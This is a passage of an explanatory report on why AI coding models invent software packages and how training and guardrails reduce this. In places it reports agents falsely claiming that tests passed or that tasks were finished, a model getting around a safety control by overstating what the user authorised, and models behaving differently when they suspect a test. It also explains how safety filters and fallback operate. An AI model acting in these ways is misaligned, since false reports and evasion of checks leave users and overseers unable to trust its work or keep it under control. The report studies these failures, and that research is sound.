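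Park prints five agent answers that together list 11 missing packages. For eight of them, the agent was told in the prompt to use the library. For example, one task asked for "the latest VulcanMind inference library", and Claude Code listed `vulcanmind` as a requirement. Two more, `serverless` and `serverless-python-requirements`, belong to the JavaScript registry npm, but Cursor listed them as Python packages. Only `opentelemetry-instrumentation-litestar` looks like a name the agent made up. The printed examples are therefore closer to the Dasu test than to Churilov's count of unprompted inventions.

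Cursor also used a real package for the wrong purpose. When a task called for the "Voila framework" to send live messages, it listed `voila`, a Python package that turns data-science notebooks into web pages. Because `voila` exists, it passed the registry check and did not count as an invented package.

All 11 missing package names were still in the agents' finished answers, so the agents either never tried to install the packages or tried and ignored the failure. An agent with a terminal can find an invented name, but only if it runs the install and acts on the result.

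### False reports of finished work

A coding agent usually finishes by writing a summary of what it did. The model generates this summary like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match the record of commands and results. In a long session, the relevant result may be hundreds of steps back, or the agent software may have shortened it to save space.

Suppose an agent changes how a program handles dates and then tries to run the project's 48 tests. The tests do not start because a database is missing. The agent makes one more edit and reports that all 48 tests passed. Its claim to have tested the code is false, but the code may still be correct, so a reviewer who reads it might find nothing wrong.

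A reviewer can check such a report against the agent's log by looking for the test command, its result and any later edits. If there was no test run, the agent invented the result. If the agent last ran the tests before its final edit, the result was real but out of date. If it ran only five of the 48 tests, it overstated the result. Yang and colleagues' figure for unfaithful work reports combines several such mismatches, so it is not the share of agents that invented test results.

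Tools make a model's claims about test results more believable. A chatbot without a terminal cannot have run any tests, so a user has good reason to doubt it if it says they passed. A coding agent often does run tests, and its true and false reports can look identical.

### What the AI companies report

The only precise figures from a developer's own tests come from Anthropic, and they suggest that newer models summarize code more honestly. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

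The 14-fold improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5 is large, but the comparison does not identify the cause because Fable 5 is both newer and more capable. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 65.2% is also well above the 37.24% of work reports that Yang and colleagues found unfaithful in real sessions. Anthropic's test probably put models in situations that encourage a dishonest summary. If so, neither model's rate on the test would predict how often users encounter one.

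Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5 was less reassuring. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another summary of the same document, describes 886 real sessions and six recurring kinds of failure at the company. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a low rate in a dedicated honesty test evidently does not rule out false statements in daily work.

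Anthropic reports that in an automated audit, the next version, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs (respond as if it had received something it had not) or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic also monitored its own use of the model and found that Mythos 5.1 got around a safety control in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

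A cheaper model also shows signs of improvement. Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 still fell short of the company's more capable models on alignment overall. The two Sonnet models belong to the same product tier, so comparing them gives better evidence for the effect of newer training than comparing Fable 5 with Sonnet 4.6, though they may also differ in size.

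Anthropic makes broader claims for Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a model that tests its own work and flags results it cannot reproduce. The page also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

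These scores do not measure hallucination. A maintainer might reject a change only because it is hard to read, and a model could invent several packages, correct all of those errors and still get a perfect score. The most comparable hallucination figures across the three companies are still those from Artificial Analysis, which cover factual questions answered without tools.

Developers' own tests have a further problem, because models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal signals indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate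 of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

If a model checks its work more carefully when it suspects a test, tests will understate its rate of false reports in normal use. In a September 2026 clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Better model or better tools?

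A low hallucination rate in a finished product can come from a model that invents little, tools that catch most of what it invents, or both. For a single type of invention, such as a nonexistent package, the relationship is:

*Delivered rate = share of tasks with an invention × share of those tasks in which an invention survives*

Two products could both deliver an invented package in 2% of tasks for different reasons. In the first, the model invents a package in 20% of tasks, and the agent repairs nine out of ten of these errors. In the second, the model invents a package in 4% of tasks, and the agent repairs half. The first product has the weaker model and the better repair process.

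The difference matters for security because an attacker can register a package name that an agent invents. If the agents try to install every package they invent, the first product is exposed to this attack in five times as many tasks. A company that reported only the 2% would hide this risk.

A product may also use more than one model. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass it to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The hallucination rate of a security tool built on Fable 5.2 could therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's errors.

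HalluHard is the best guide to how much the model and search each contribute, because it tested the same models with and without search. GPT-5.2 had a lower hallucination rate than the smallest GPT-5 model even without search, and search then halved the remaining rate, so both contributed to its low final rate. Search did not help Claude Opus 4.5 with code, so its advantage over Haiku there came entirely from the model. No similar comparison exists for terminal or repository access, so it remains unclear how much of a current coding agent's reliability comes from its ability to run and read code.

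## How does training change the rate of hallucination?

Training alone can greatly change a model's hallucination rate. Retraining cut one small coding model's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66%, but halved its score on a programming test. A newer method achieved a similar reduction in another small model without that loss. Training for reasoning can have the opposite effect, and it made two open-weight models less likely to abstain from answering. There seem to be no comparable published experiments on frontier models, so explanations for their advantage are still partly guesswork.

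### Why pretraining produces invented facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They show this by using the language model itself to classify statements.

The judge takes a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can take this test without further training. A statement passes as valid if its probability is above 1 ÷ *E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors. With *V* for the number of valid statements, the result is:

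*Share of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × share of wrong verdicts − V ÷ E − δ*

The last term, δ (delta), measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

The proof deals with the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1 ÷ *E*, which is more than twice the statement's weight in the test. If the model rejects valid statements, those statements still make up a share of the training text, so low-probability statements must make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output. Valid low-probability statements can make up at most *V* ÷ *E* of the output, and errors make up the rest of that share.

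Suppose a model gives wrong verdicts on 10% of the test, there are 100 plausible errors for each valid statement, and δ is 2%. Then at least 17% of what it writes will be errors (20% − 1% − 2%).

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real text to raise the rate. The bound is informative only when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Package names meet the first condition, because people could combine ordinary words into far more names than the 573,000 packages on PyPI. Pretraining usually makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

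Post-training can break that calibration, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and responds "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining does not produce such a program because it would match the training text very poorly.

### Packages that the model saw once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound from how often each fact appears. Let *s* be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *m* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* the number of examples. Then, with at least 99% probability:

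*Share of errors ≥ s − 2 ÷ m − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ*

For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a billion examples, 20% of them seen once, and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With only a million examples, it falls to about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger in small collections.

Facts seen once matter because of a statistical method that Alan Turing devised. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the share of the sample that appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

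The right Python package for reading files from an obscure laboratory instrument might appear only once in the training text, in a forum reply. If many packages appear only once, users will often ask about tasks whose package never appeared at all. A model that answers anyway has to make up a plausible name.

The theorem fits packages less neatly than birthdays. Package names contain clues, since plug-ins for the web framework Flask often begin with `flask-`, and a task may have several suitable packages or need none. A model can also avoid rarely seen packages by writing the code with a well-known library. The share of packages seen once is therefore not a forecast of the package hallucination rate. Outsiders also cannot calculate that share for most frontier models, because the developers do not publish their training data.

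Training text can also teach wrong names. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 version of this theory defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents, with no separate notion of truth. A nickname that tutorials regularly use for a package would therefore count as a fact, even though a registry check would count it as a hallucination. Churilov suspects that names of this kind led to the inventions that all five models shared.

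Other errors occur because the model mishandles information it has. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and reliably gets 1. A more capable model or a longer chain of reasoning can fix this kind of mistake, but neither can supply the name of a package that the training text never mentioned.

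### Why post-training can reward guessing

Post-training removes some errors, including common misconceptions that a model copied from its training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that it leaves many confident guesses because of how developers score their models.

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with confidence *p* in its best guess has an expected score of *p* if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model picks someone's birthday at random.

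Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for a wrong answer. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's change to a real software project passes the project's tests. A model that admits it can't fix the bug gets the same score as one whose patch fails because it calls a function that doesn't exist.

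Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If *t* is the confidence that a model should have before it answers, the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), and the expected score for answering is:

*Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or three points, though the paper prints two. The table shows the expected score for answering under three rules, when abstaining always scores zero.

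| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | One point off (*t* = 0.5) | Three points off (*t* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The Omniscience Index uses the one-point penalty, so a developer optimising a model for it would want the model to answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong, which is a low standard for an install command that runs without review.

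Kalai and colleagues also want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. A model could then answer a question at *t* = 0.5 and decline the same question at *t* = 0.9, and researchers could check whether its error rate changed with the threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the value the testers chose can determine whether a model that often declines scores higher than one that rarely does.

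The mathematics shows what a scoring rule rewards, but not how strongly the rule has influenced any particular model. A benchmark affects a model only if the model's developer trains or selects models to do well on it. A model also has more options when asked for code than when asked a factual question, because a program can be partly right or can avoid the unfamiliar package.

### Two OpenAI models with similar knowledge

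On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The results give an idea of how much models with about the same amount of knowledge can differ in their tendency to guess.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

For every hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank o4-mini higher. The formula for the AA hallucination rate would give o4-mini 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33%.

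The two models' accuracy is too close for greater knowledge to explain the drop in wrong answers. A change in post-training is the most likely cause, although Kalai and colleagues do not describe how the models' training differed. The questions were purely factual, so the drop may not extend to coding, where a model that declines to guess a date may still guess the name of a package.

### Fine-tuning on valid packages

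The best evidence that training alone can reduce invented packages comes from experiments that change a model's weights and then test it without tools or filters. In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues did this with DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, one of the better open-weight models in their main test, and CodeLlama 7B, one of the worst. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the package lists that models had produced in the main experiment, each paired with the code or the request it belonged to.
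2. They filtered out the hallucinated packages.
3. They trained both models further on the 560,000 samples that remained.
4. They measured the package hallucination rate again, and ran the HumanEval programming test to see whether the models could still write working code.

The hallucination rate fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder, lower than any commercial model's in the same study, and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama. But DeepSeek Coder's HumanEval score dropped from 51.4% to 25.3%, so it failed about 43 more of the 164 problems. CodeLlama's score started lower and dropped less, from 19.6% to 16.4%.

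The training samples may explain the damage. They trained the models to respond with lists of packages, and long training on one narrow task can weaken a model's other abilities. Such a large loss also makes the lower hallucination rate less useful, since few developers would accept a model that names real packages but writes broken programs.

The paper's main text does not mention holding out any requests for the final test. If the researchers tested the models on requests they had also used to produce training samples, part of the improvement could come from memorizing particular answers.

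Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

### Unlearning invented names

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents adaptive unlearning, a method intended to avoid the loss of coding ability. Unlike the 2024 fine-tuning, which used only good examples, it also trains against bad ones, and it targets each correction at the package name instead of the whole response.

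The researchers began with 20 Python requests that had led the original model to name at least one real and one invented package. The training then runs in a loop:

1. The current model writes code for each request and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI list. It then labels every token in the response as part of a real package name, part of an invented one, or neither.
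3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones, and holds all other tokens close to their original probabilities.
4. The model trains on the same saved responses several times before it writes new ones.
5. When a request stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues with the new wording.

Each kind of token has its own loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

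*Total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on everything else*

The first and third losses are the ordinary ones for predicting text. The second compares the probability of an invented name with its probability in a reference copy of the original model, and it shrinks towards zero as the name becomes less likely. This helps avoid a problem with a simpler method, which just maximises the error on unwanted text and can make the model produce gibberish. In early trials without the third loss, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly.

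In one example, the model was asked for a web framework that supports two Python standards, WSGI and ASGI. It first recommended packages called `wsgi` and `asgi`. During training, the probability of these names fell almost to zero, while `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` became near certain. Both new names pass the registry check, but `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it. A model can learn to give valid names that are not especially helpful.

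The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier fine-tuning. The two studies used different requests, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Model | Training method | Invented packages, before and after | HumanEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Fine-tuning | 16.14% to 2.66% | 51.4% to 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Fine-tuning | 26.28% to 10.27% | 19.6% to 16.4% |
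| DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 | Adaptive unlearning | 21.23% to 2.56% | 66.5% to 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 27.75% to 6.13% | 81.1% to 73.2% |

Across four coding tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the 16-billion-parameter model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers suspect that the training signal was weaker for the larger model because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, but they did not test this.

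In the 7-billion-parameter model, the method needed both reinforcement of real package names and suppression of invented ones to reach a rate of 2.56%. Reinforcement alone left the rate at 12.06%, and suppression alone left it at 12.42%. In the larger model, nearly all of the reduction came from suppression, which cut the rate to 7.11% on its own, while reinforcement alone left it at 24.08%. Good examples may therefore not be enough to stop a model from inventing packages.

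Rewording the requests also reduced the smaller model's rate, which stayed above 10% without rewording and fell to 3.9% with six rewordings per request. Ten rewordings gave a higher rate than six, at 6.3%.

### How far the result reaches

The *LLM Ghostbusters* test set contains 40 requests that the model had not seen, but ChatGPT wrote them as two variants of each of the 20 training requests. The result therefore shows that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but it is unknown whether it would carry over to new tasks that need other packages.

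The change was also less confined to package names than the researchers suggest. They used KL divergence to measure how far the retrained model's probabilities had moved from the original's. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the shift was 1.42 for package questions, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for code. The model's answers outside programming may have changed in ways that coding tests would not detect.

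Gradient ascent, a simpler method that only lowers the probability of the invented names, also did fairly well. It cut the smaller model's hallucination rate to 7.2% and left its coding average unchanged.

Adaptive unlearning needs a registry check only during training. A developer could then release the weights, and anyone who downloaded them would get the lower hallucination rate without running a check. But training also builds any mistakes in the package list into the model. If an attacker had registered `wsgi` before training began, the check would have labelled it as real, and training would have made the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend training only with a list audited for malicious packages.

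### Training for reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. If the scoring argument is right, this training could discourage models from abstaining, because abstaining earns no reward.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions leave out a necessary fact, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. The researchers made others by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics and science problems. Their broad definition of abstention includes answers with caveats, which Dasu and colleagues would have counted as hallucinations if the model still supplied the code.

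DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B from Qwen 2.5 32B, so these two pairs of open-weight models allowed a fairly clean comparison of results before and after reasoning training. The training reduced abstention on the unanswerable questions by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted.

The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave definite answers, sometimes after making up the missing fact. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable problems, but it did not get better at abstaining on unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it got worse.

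Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its post-training. It started from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and went through three stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests with good responses | Mostly an increase, but a sharp drop when a question lacked context |
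| Preference training | Pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred | Mostly an increase |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Points for answers that software can check | A decrease |

The 70-billion-parameter version gave consistent results. Post-training therefore has no single effect on abstention, and the last stage could undo some of what the model learned in the first two. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers discourages models from admitting uncertainty, but they did not retrain a model with a different reward to test this.

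Earlier results from OpenAI suggest the opposite. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that they may use their reasoning to identify questions they can't answer. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the two matched pairs because the models may differ in other ways and the questions all had answers. Still, among reasoning models, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. Reasoning models can evidently abstain rarely or often, and what the training rewards probably matters more than whether a model reasons.

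A reward can also encourage a model to report its uncertainty. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained models to state a confidence with each answer, using this rule, in which *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence:

*Reward = c − (q − c)²*

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. The models became much better calibrated without becoming less accurate. A coding tool could withhold answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold, but someone would first have to show that the confidence is equally reliable for package names.

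None of the AbstentionBench questions involved software, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. But an unsolvable mathematics problem resembles an impossible programming request, and the reasoning models in the Dasu test also differed widely.

### Familiar names inside the model

Models' internal activity offers some evidence about why they answer when they should abstain. Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google's Gemma 2 models contain separate signals for familiar and unfamiliar names, such as those of films and athletes. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal made the chat model decline questions about familiar people, and strengthening the "familiar" one made it invent details about people who did not exist. The researchers had found both signals in the base model, the version without chat training, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

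Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By default, the model declined to answer, and recognising a name switched that default off. When the researchers activated the signals for a known name, the model made up an answer about Michael Batkin, a fictional person about whom it would normally have declined to answer.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, and this could produce the errors that developers see with packages. The fictional `dotenv-vault-lite`, for example, begins with the name of a real and very popular package, `dotenv`. If that is enough to trigger recognition, the model will write instructions that it has no knowledge to support. Nobody seems to have tested this with package names, but it would fit the Dasu results, in which models accepted nearly every fictional npm package that had a plausible name.

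*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models similarly represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. If the information is already there, better post-training could teach a model to act on it without adding knowledge.

### Why might frontier models do better?

In a 2025 interview with Ars Technica, Spracklen guessed that size was the main reason OpenAI's models invented fewer packages than the open-weight ones, and thought that training data, fine-tuning and safety training probably contributed. In their 2024 paper, Spracklen and colleagues described the underlying causes as an open question and did not run an experiment to separate them.

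Some evidence suggests that larger models hallucinate less, but most of it compares models that also differ in other ways. Larger models in the same family usually invent fewer packages, yet gpt-oss 20B and 120B did equally badly on impossible requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented packages slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. On AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. A larger model can remember more of the rare packages in its training text, but its size doesn't help with packages that the text never mentioned. Kalai and colleagues add that knowing little can make honesty easier. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some has to estimate how confident it should be in its answer.

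Better training data is a plausible explanation, but researchers have hardly tested it. It fits the 2024 models' higher rates on recent topics, but it can't be the full explanation. The 2024 study included several models each from the GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek families. Models in a family presumably learned from much the same text, yet most invented names came from only one model. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on text that mentions certain packages often and the other on text that hardly mentions them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for code.

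Reasoning made the matched open-weight models abstain less, but it lowered two OpenAI models' overall hallucination rates on HalluHard's coding tasks. These mixed results make reasoning an unlikely main cause of the frontier models' advantage. It also can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's low rates, because that model predates OpenAI's reasoning models.

Post-training has the strongest experimental support as a cause of fewer hallucinations, because fine-tuning and adaptive unlearning reduced invented packages in models whose size and pretraining stayed the same. However, the models tested had at most 16 billion parameters, and both methods targeted package names directly. Developers of frontier models might instead have reduced invented packages as a side effect of general training for accuracy, or by teaching models to stick to well-known packages, as the best models of 2024 mostly did.

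## Do guardrails remove hallucinations from code?

Safety filters do not remove hallucinations from code, because they screen for harmful content and an invented package usually looks harmless. Factual checks work better. One system cut invented packages in install commands to zero by allowing only package names from a list. Checks on function names catch less, and no check on names can detect a false claim about real code.

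### One invented package, three controls

Suppose a developer asks a model for code that loads settings from a file, and the response includes `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`. Nobody has published a package with that name, so the command fails but does no damage.

A safety filter estimates whether a request or its response belongs to a forbidden category, such as malware or dangerous biology. Code that loads settings fits none of these categories, so the filter lets the response through unchanged.

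Fallback passes a request to a different model, but Anthropic's version does this only after a safety filter has declined the request. The filter declined nothing here, so the user gets the first model's answer, including the invented package.

A factual check looks up the install command's package name on npm and finds no such package. The software can then block the response, warn the user, or tell the model about the problem and ask for a new answer. Deleting the install command would not be enough, because the rest of the code would still import the package.

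### What safety filters look for

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of declined requests: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other breaches of the company's usage policy. None covers false statements or software that does not exist.

These filters affect some coding requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists exploits, malware, attack tools and a narrow set of AI engineering tasks, such as infrastructure for training a model across many machines. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds penetration testing and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Users can still ask these Opus models to write secure code or scan source code for flaws.

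The filters also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A developer asking a harmless question about settings could therefore trigger one if the repository contains exploit code. Even then, the filter would not flag an invented package.

Anthropic distinguishes refusals by the model itself, which this report counts as training, from blocks by a filter. Both produce the same "refusal" status, but a separate field gives the filter's category. A researcher who counted only the status would mix the effects of training and guardrails.

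Anthropic's descriptions of its filters do not mention looking up packages in a registry. OpenAI, Google or GitHub could run such a check in their coding products, but a low rate of invented packages would not prove that they do, because the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek Coder that Spracklen and colleagues tested reached a rate of 2.66% through training alone. Better evidence would be a company's own documentation, or a test in which the product blocks or corrects a nonexistent package name that the model is known to have produced.

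### What "Default Fallback" means

The label "Default Fallback" beside Artificial Analysis's results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 refers to a setting in Anthropic's programming interface (API). When a safety filter declines a request, the API sends it to another model that Anthropic recommends for that category of request. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic recommends no other model, the refusal stands. Server errors and wrong answers do not trigger the fallback.

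Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on, but it is on by default in Claude Code. After Claude Code switches models, the older model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. One flagged file can therefore determine which model writes most of the code in a session. The older model could invent more or fewer packages than the original, and there seems to be no published comparison.

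A score with this label combines the answers of two or more models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. It also fell back on about 8% of tasks in the company's broader Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions. The effect on software questions may therefore be smaller, but Artificial Analysis does not give a separate figure.

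Fallback to a second model can change a hallucination rate. In a made-up example, a model handles 90 of 100 questions itself, getting 60 right and 20 wrong and abstaining on 10. Its own AA hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. A second model handles the other ten, getting five right and one wrong and abstaining on four. The combined rate is 21 ÷ 35, or 60%, which makes the first model look more cautious than it is. If the second model guessed more often, the combined rate could be higher than the first model's.

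Some testers count declined requests as failures instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, compares Fable 5's scores under both methods in tests by the company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its score on the overall Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A chart in the article gives a fallback rate of 100% on the test ProgramBench, so a result under Fable 5's name can depend heavily on Opus 4.8.

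The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect, the institute's testing software, records which model produced each response, so researchers can separate the models' results. It also warns that a refusal without fallback typically scores zero, just like a failed attempt at the task. In a package study, a refusal would instead make the model look better by lowering the generation-level hallucination rate, because a response without packages contains no invented ones.

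### Giving the model real package names

Retrieval aims to prevent inventions by giving the model real names before it answers. Spracklen and colleagues tested it for Python in 2024:

1. They took the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI.
2. Llama 2 wrote five questions that each package could help answer. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 65,000 statements linking a package to a topic.
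3. For each programming request, software found the five statements closest to it in meaning.
4. The software added these statements to the prompt, and the model then answered.

They also tested self-correction, in which the model judges its own package names and tries again if it considers any invalid. The table compares both methods with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
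|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-correction | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retrieval halved CodeLlama's rate of invented packages but lowered DeepSeek Coder's by only about a quarter. Fine-tuning made DeepSeek Coder much worse at programming, but lowered its rate far more than retrieval did. Adding retrieval and self-correction to fine-tuning lowered each model's rate by less than another percentage point.

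In 2026, Djire and colleagues tested retrieval, self-correction and greedy decoding on eight small open-weight models. Greedy decoding removes randomness by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The figures below are unweighted averages of the eight models' mention-level rates.

| Language | No defence | Retrieval | Self-correction | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% | 19.4% |
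| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 31.9% | 30.3% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| All four | 29.7% | 18.1% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Retrieval had the lowest average hallucination rate overall but raised the JavaScript rate by 12.7 percentage points. Seven of the eight models did worse in JavaScript with retrieval, and the rate for Gemma 3 1B rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the npm index or the retrieval settings but did not identify the cause. A company that checked only the overall average could introduce retrieval without noticing the harm to JavaScript users.

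Even in the other languages, retrieval might help less with ordinary questions than these results suggest. Every request came from the description of a popular package, and the retrieval system searched records from the same registries, so a suitable package was probably easy to find. The researchers also tested retrieval only with package lists and did not include it in their later tests of complete programs.

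### Asking the model to check itself

Self-correction needs no outside record, so it depends on whether the model can recognise names it has invented. In the 2024 test, CodeLlama called most names valid, so its hallucination rate hardly changed. In the 2026 test, Llama 3.1 8B's Python rate fell from 24.5% to 10.8%. The rate for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 12.6% to 26.4%.

On average, self-correction did no better than greedy decoding, which needs no extra rounds of generation. The benefit also did not reliably carry over to complete programs, where self-correction increased the number of both invented and real packages.

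Frontier models might recognise more of the package names they invent, but neither study tested self-correction on a frontier model. When invented names are rare, self-correction can also reject more real packages than invented ones. Suppose a model names 1,000 packages, 40 of them invented, and judges 90% of both real and invented names correctly. It would catch 36 invented packages but also reject 96 real ones, so almost three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. A registry lookup is a better way to check whether a package exists.

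### Requests that already contain a fake name

Djire and colleagues also wrote 4,000 prompts that told the models to install and use nonexistent packages. Without a defence, 46.6% to 92.5% of the packages the models named did not exist, depending on the model and language. Most models also accepted fictional packages in the similar Dasu requests.

Either retrieval or self-correction had the lowest hallucination rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The lowest overall was 11.4%, for Gemma 3 4B with retrieval in Python. But in Ruby, the rates with retrieval ranged from 64% to 87%. Retrieval suggests real packages without removing the fake name from the prompt, so the model can still follow the user's instruction.

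Greedy decoding gave little protection. If the user has just supplied a fake package name, that name may be the most probable continuation. Checking the package registry after the model answers would work better here, because it would flag the missing package whether the user or the model mentioned it first.

### Real packages that do not help

A defence can also lower the hallucination rate by making the model recommend less. Djire and colleagues designed a package utility score to detect this. For each request, they built a reference set from the package behind the request and others with similar descriptions. The score combines precision, the share of the named packages that are in the set, with recall, the share of the set that the model named:

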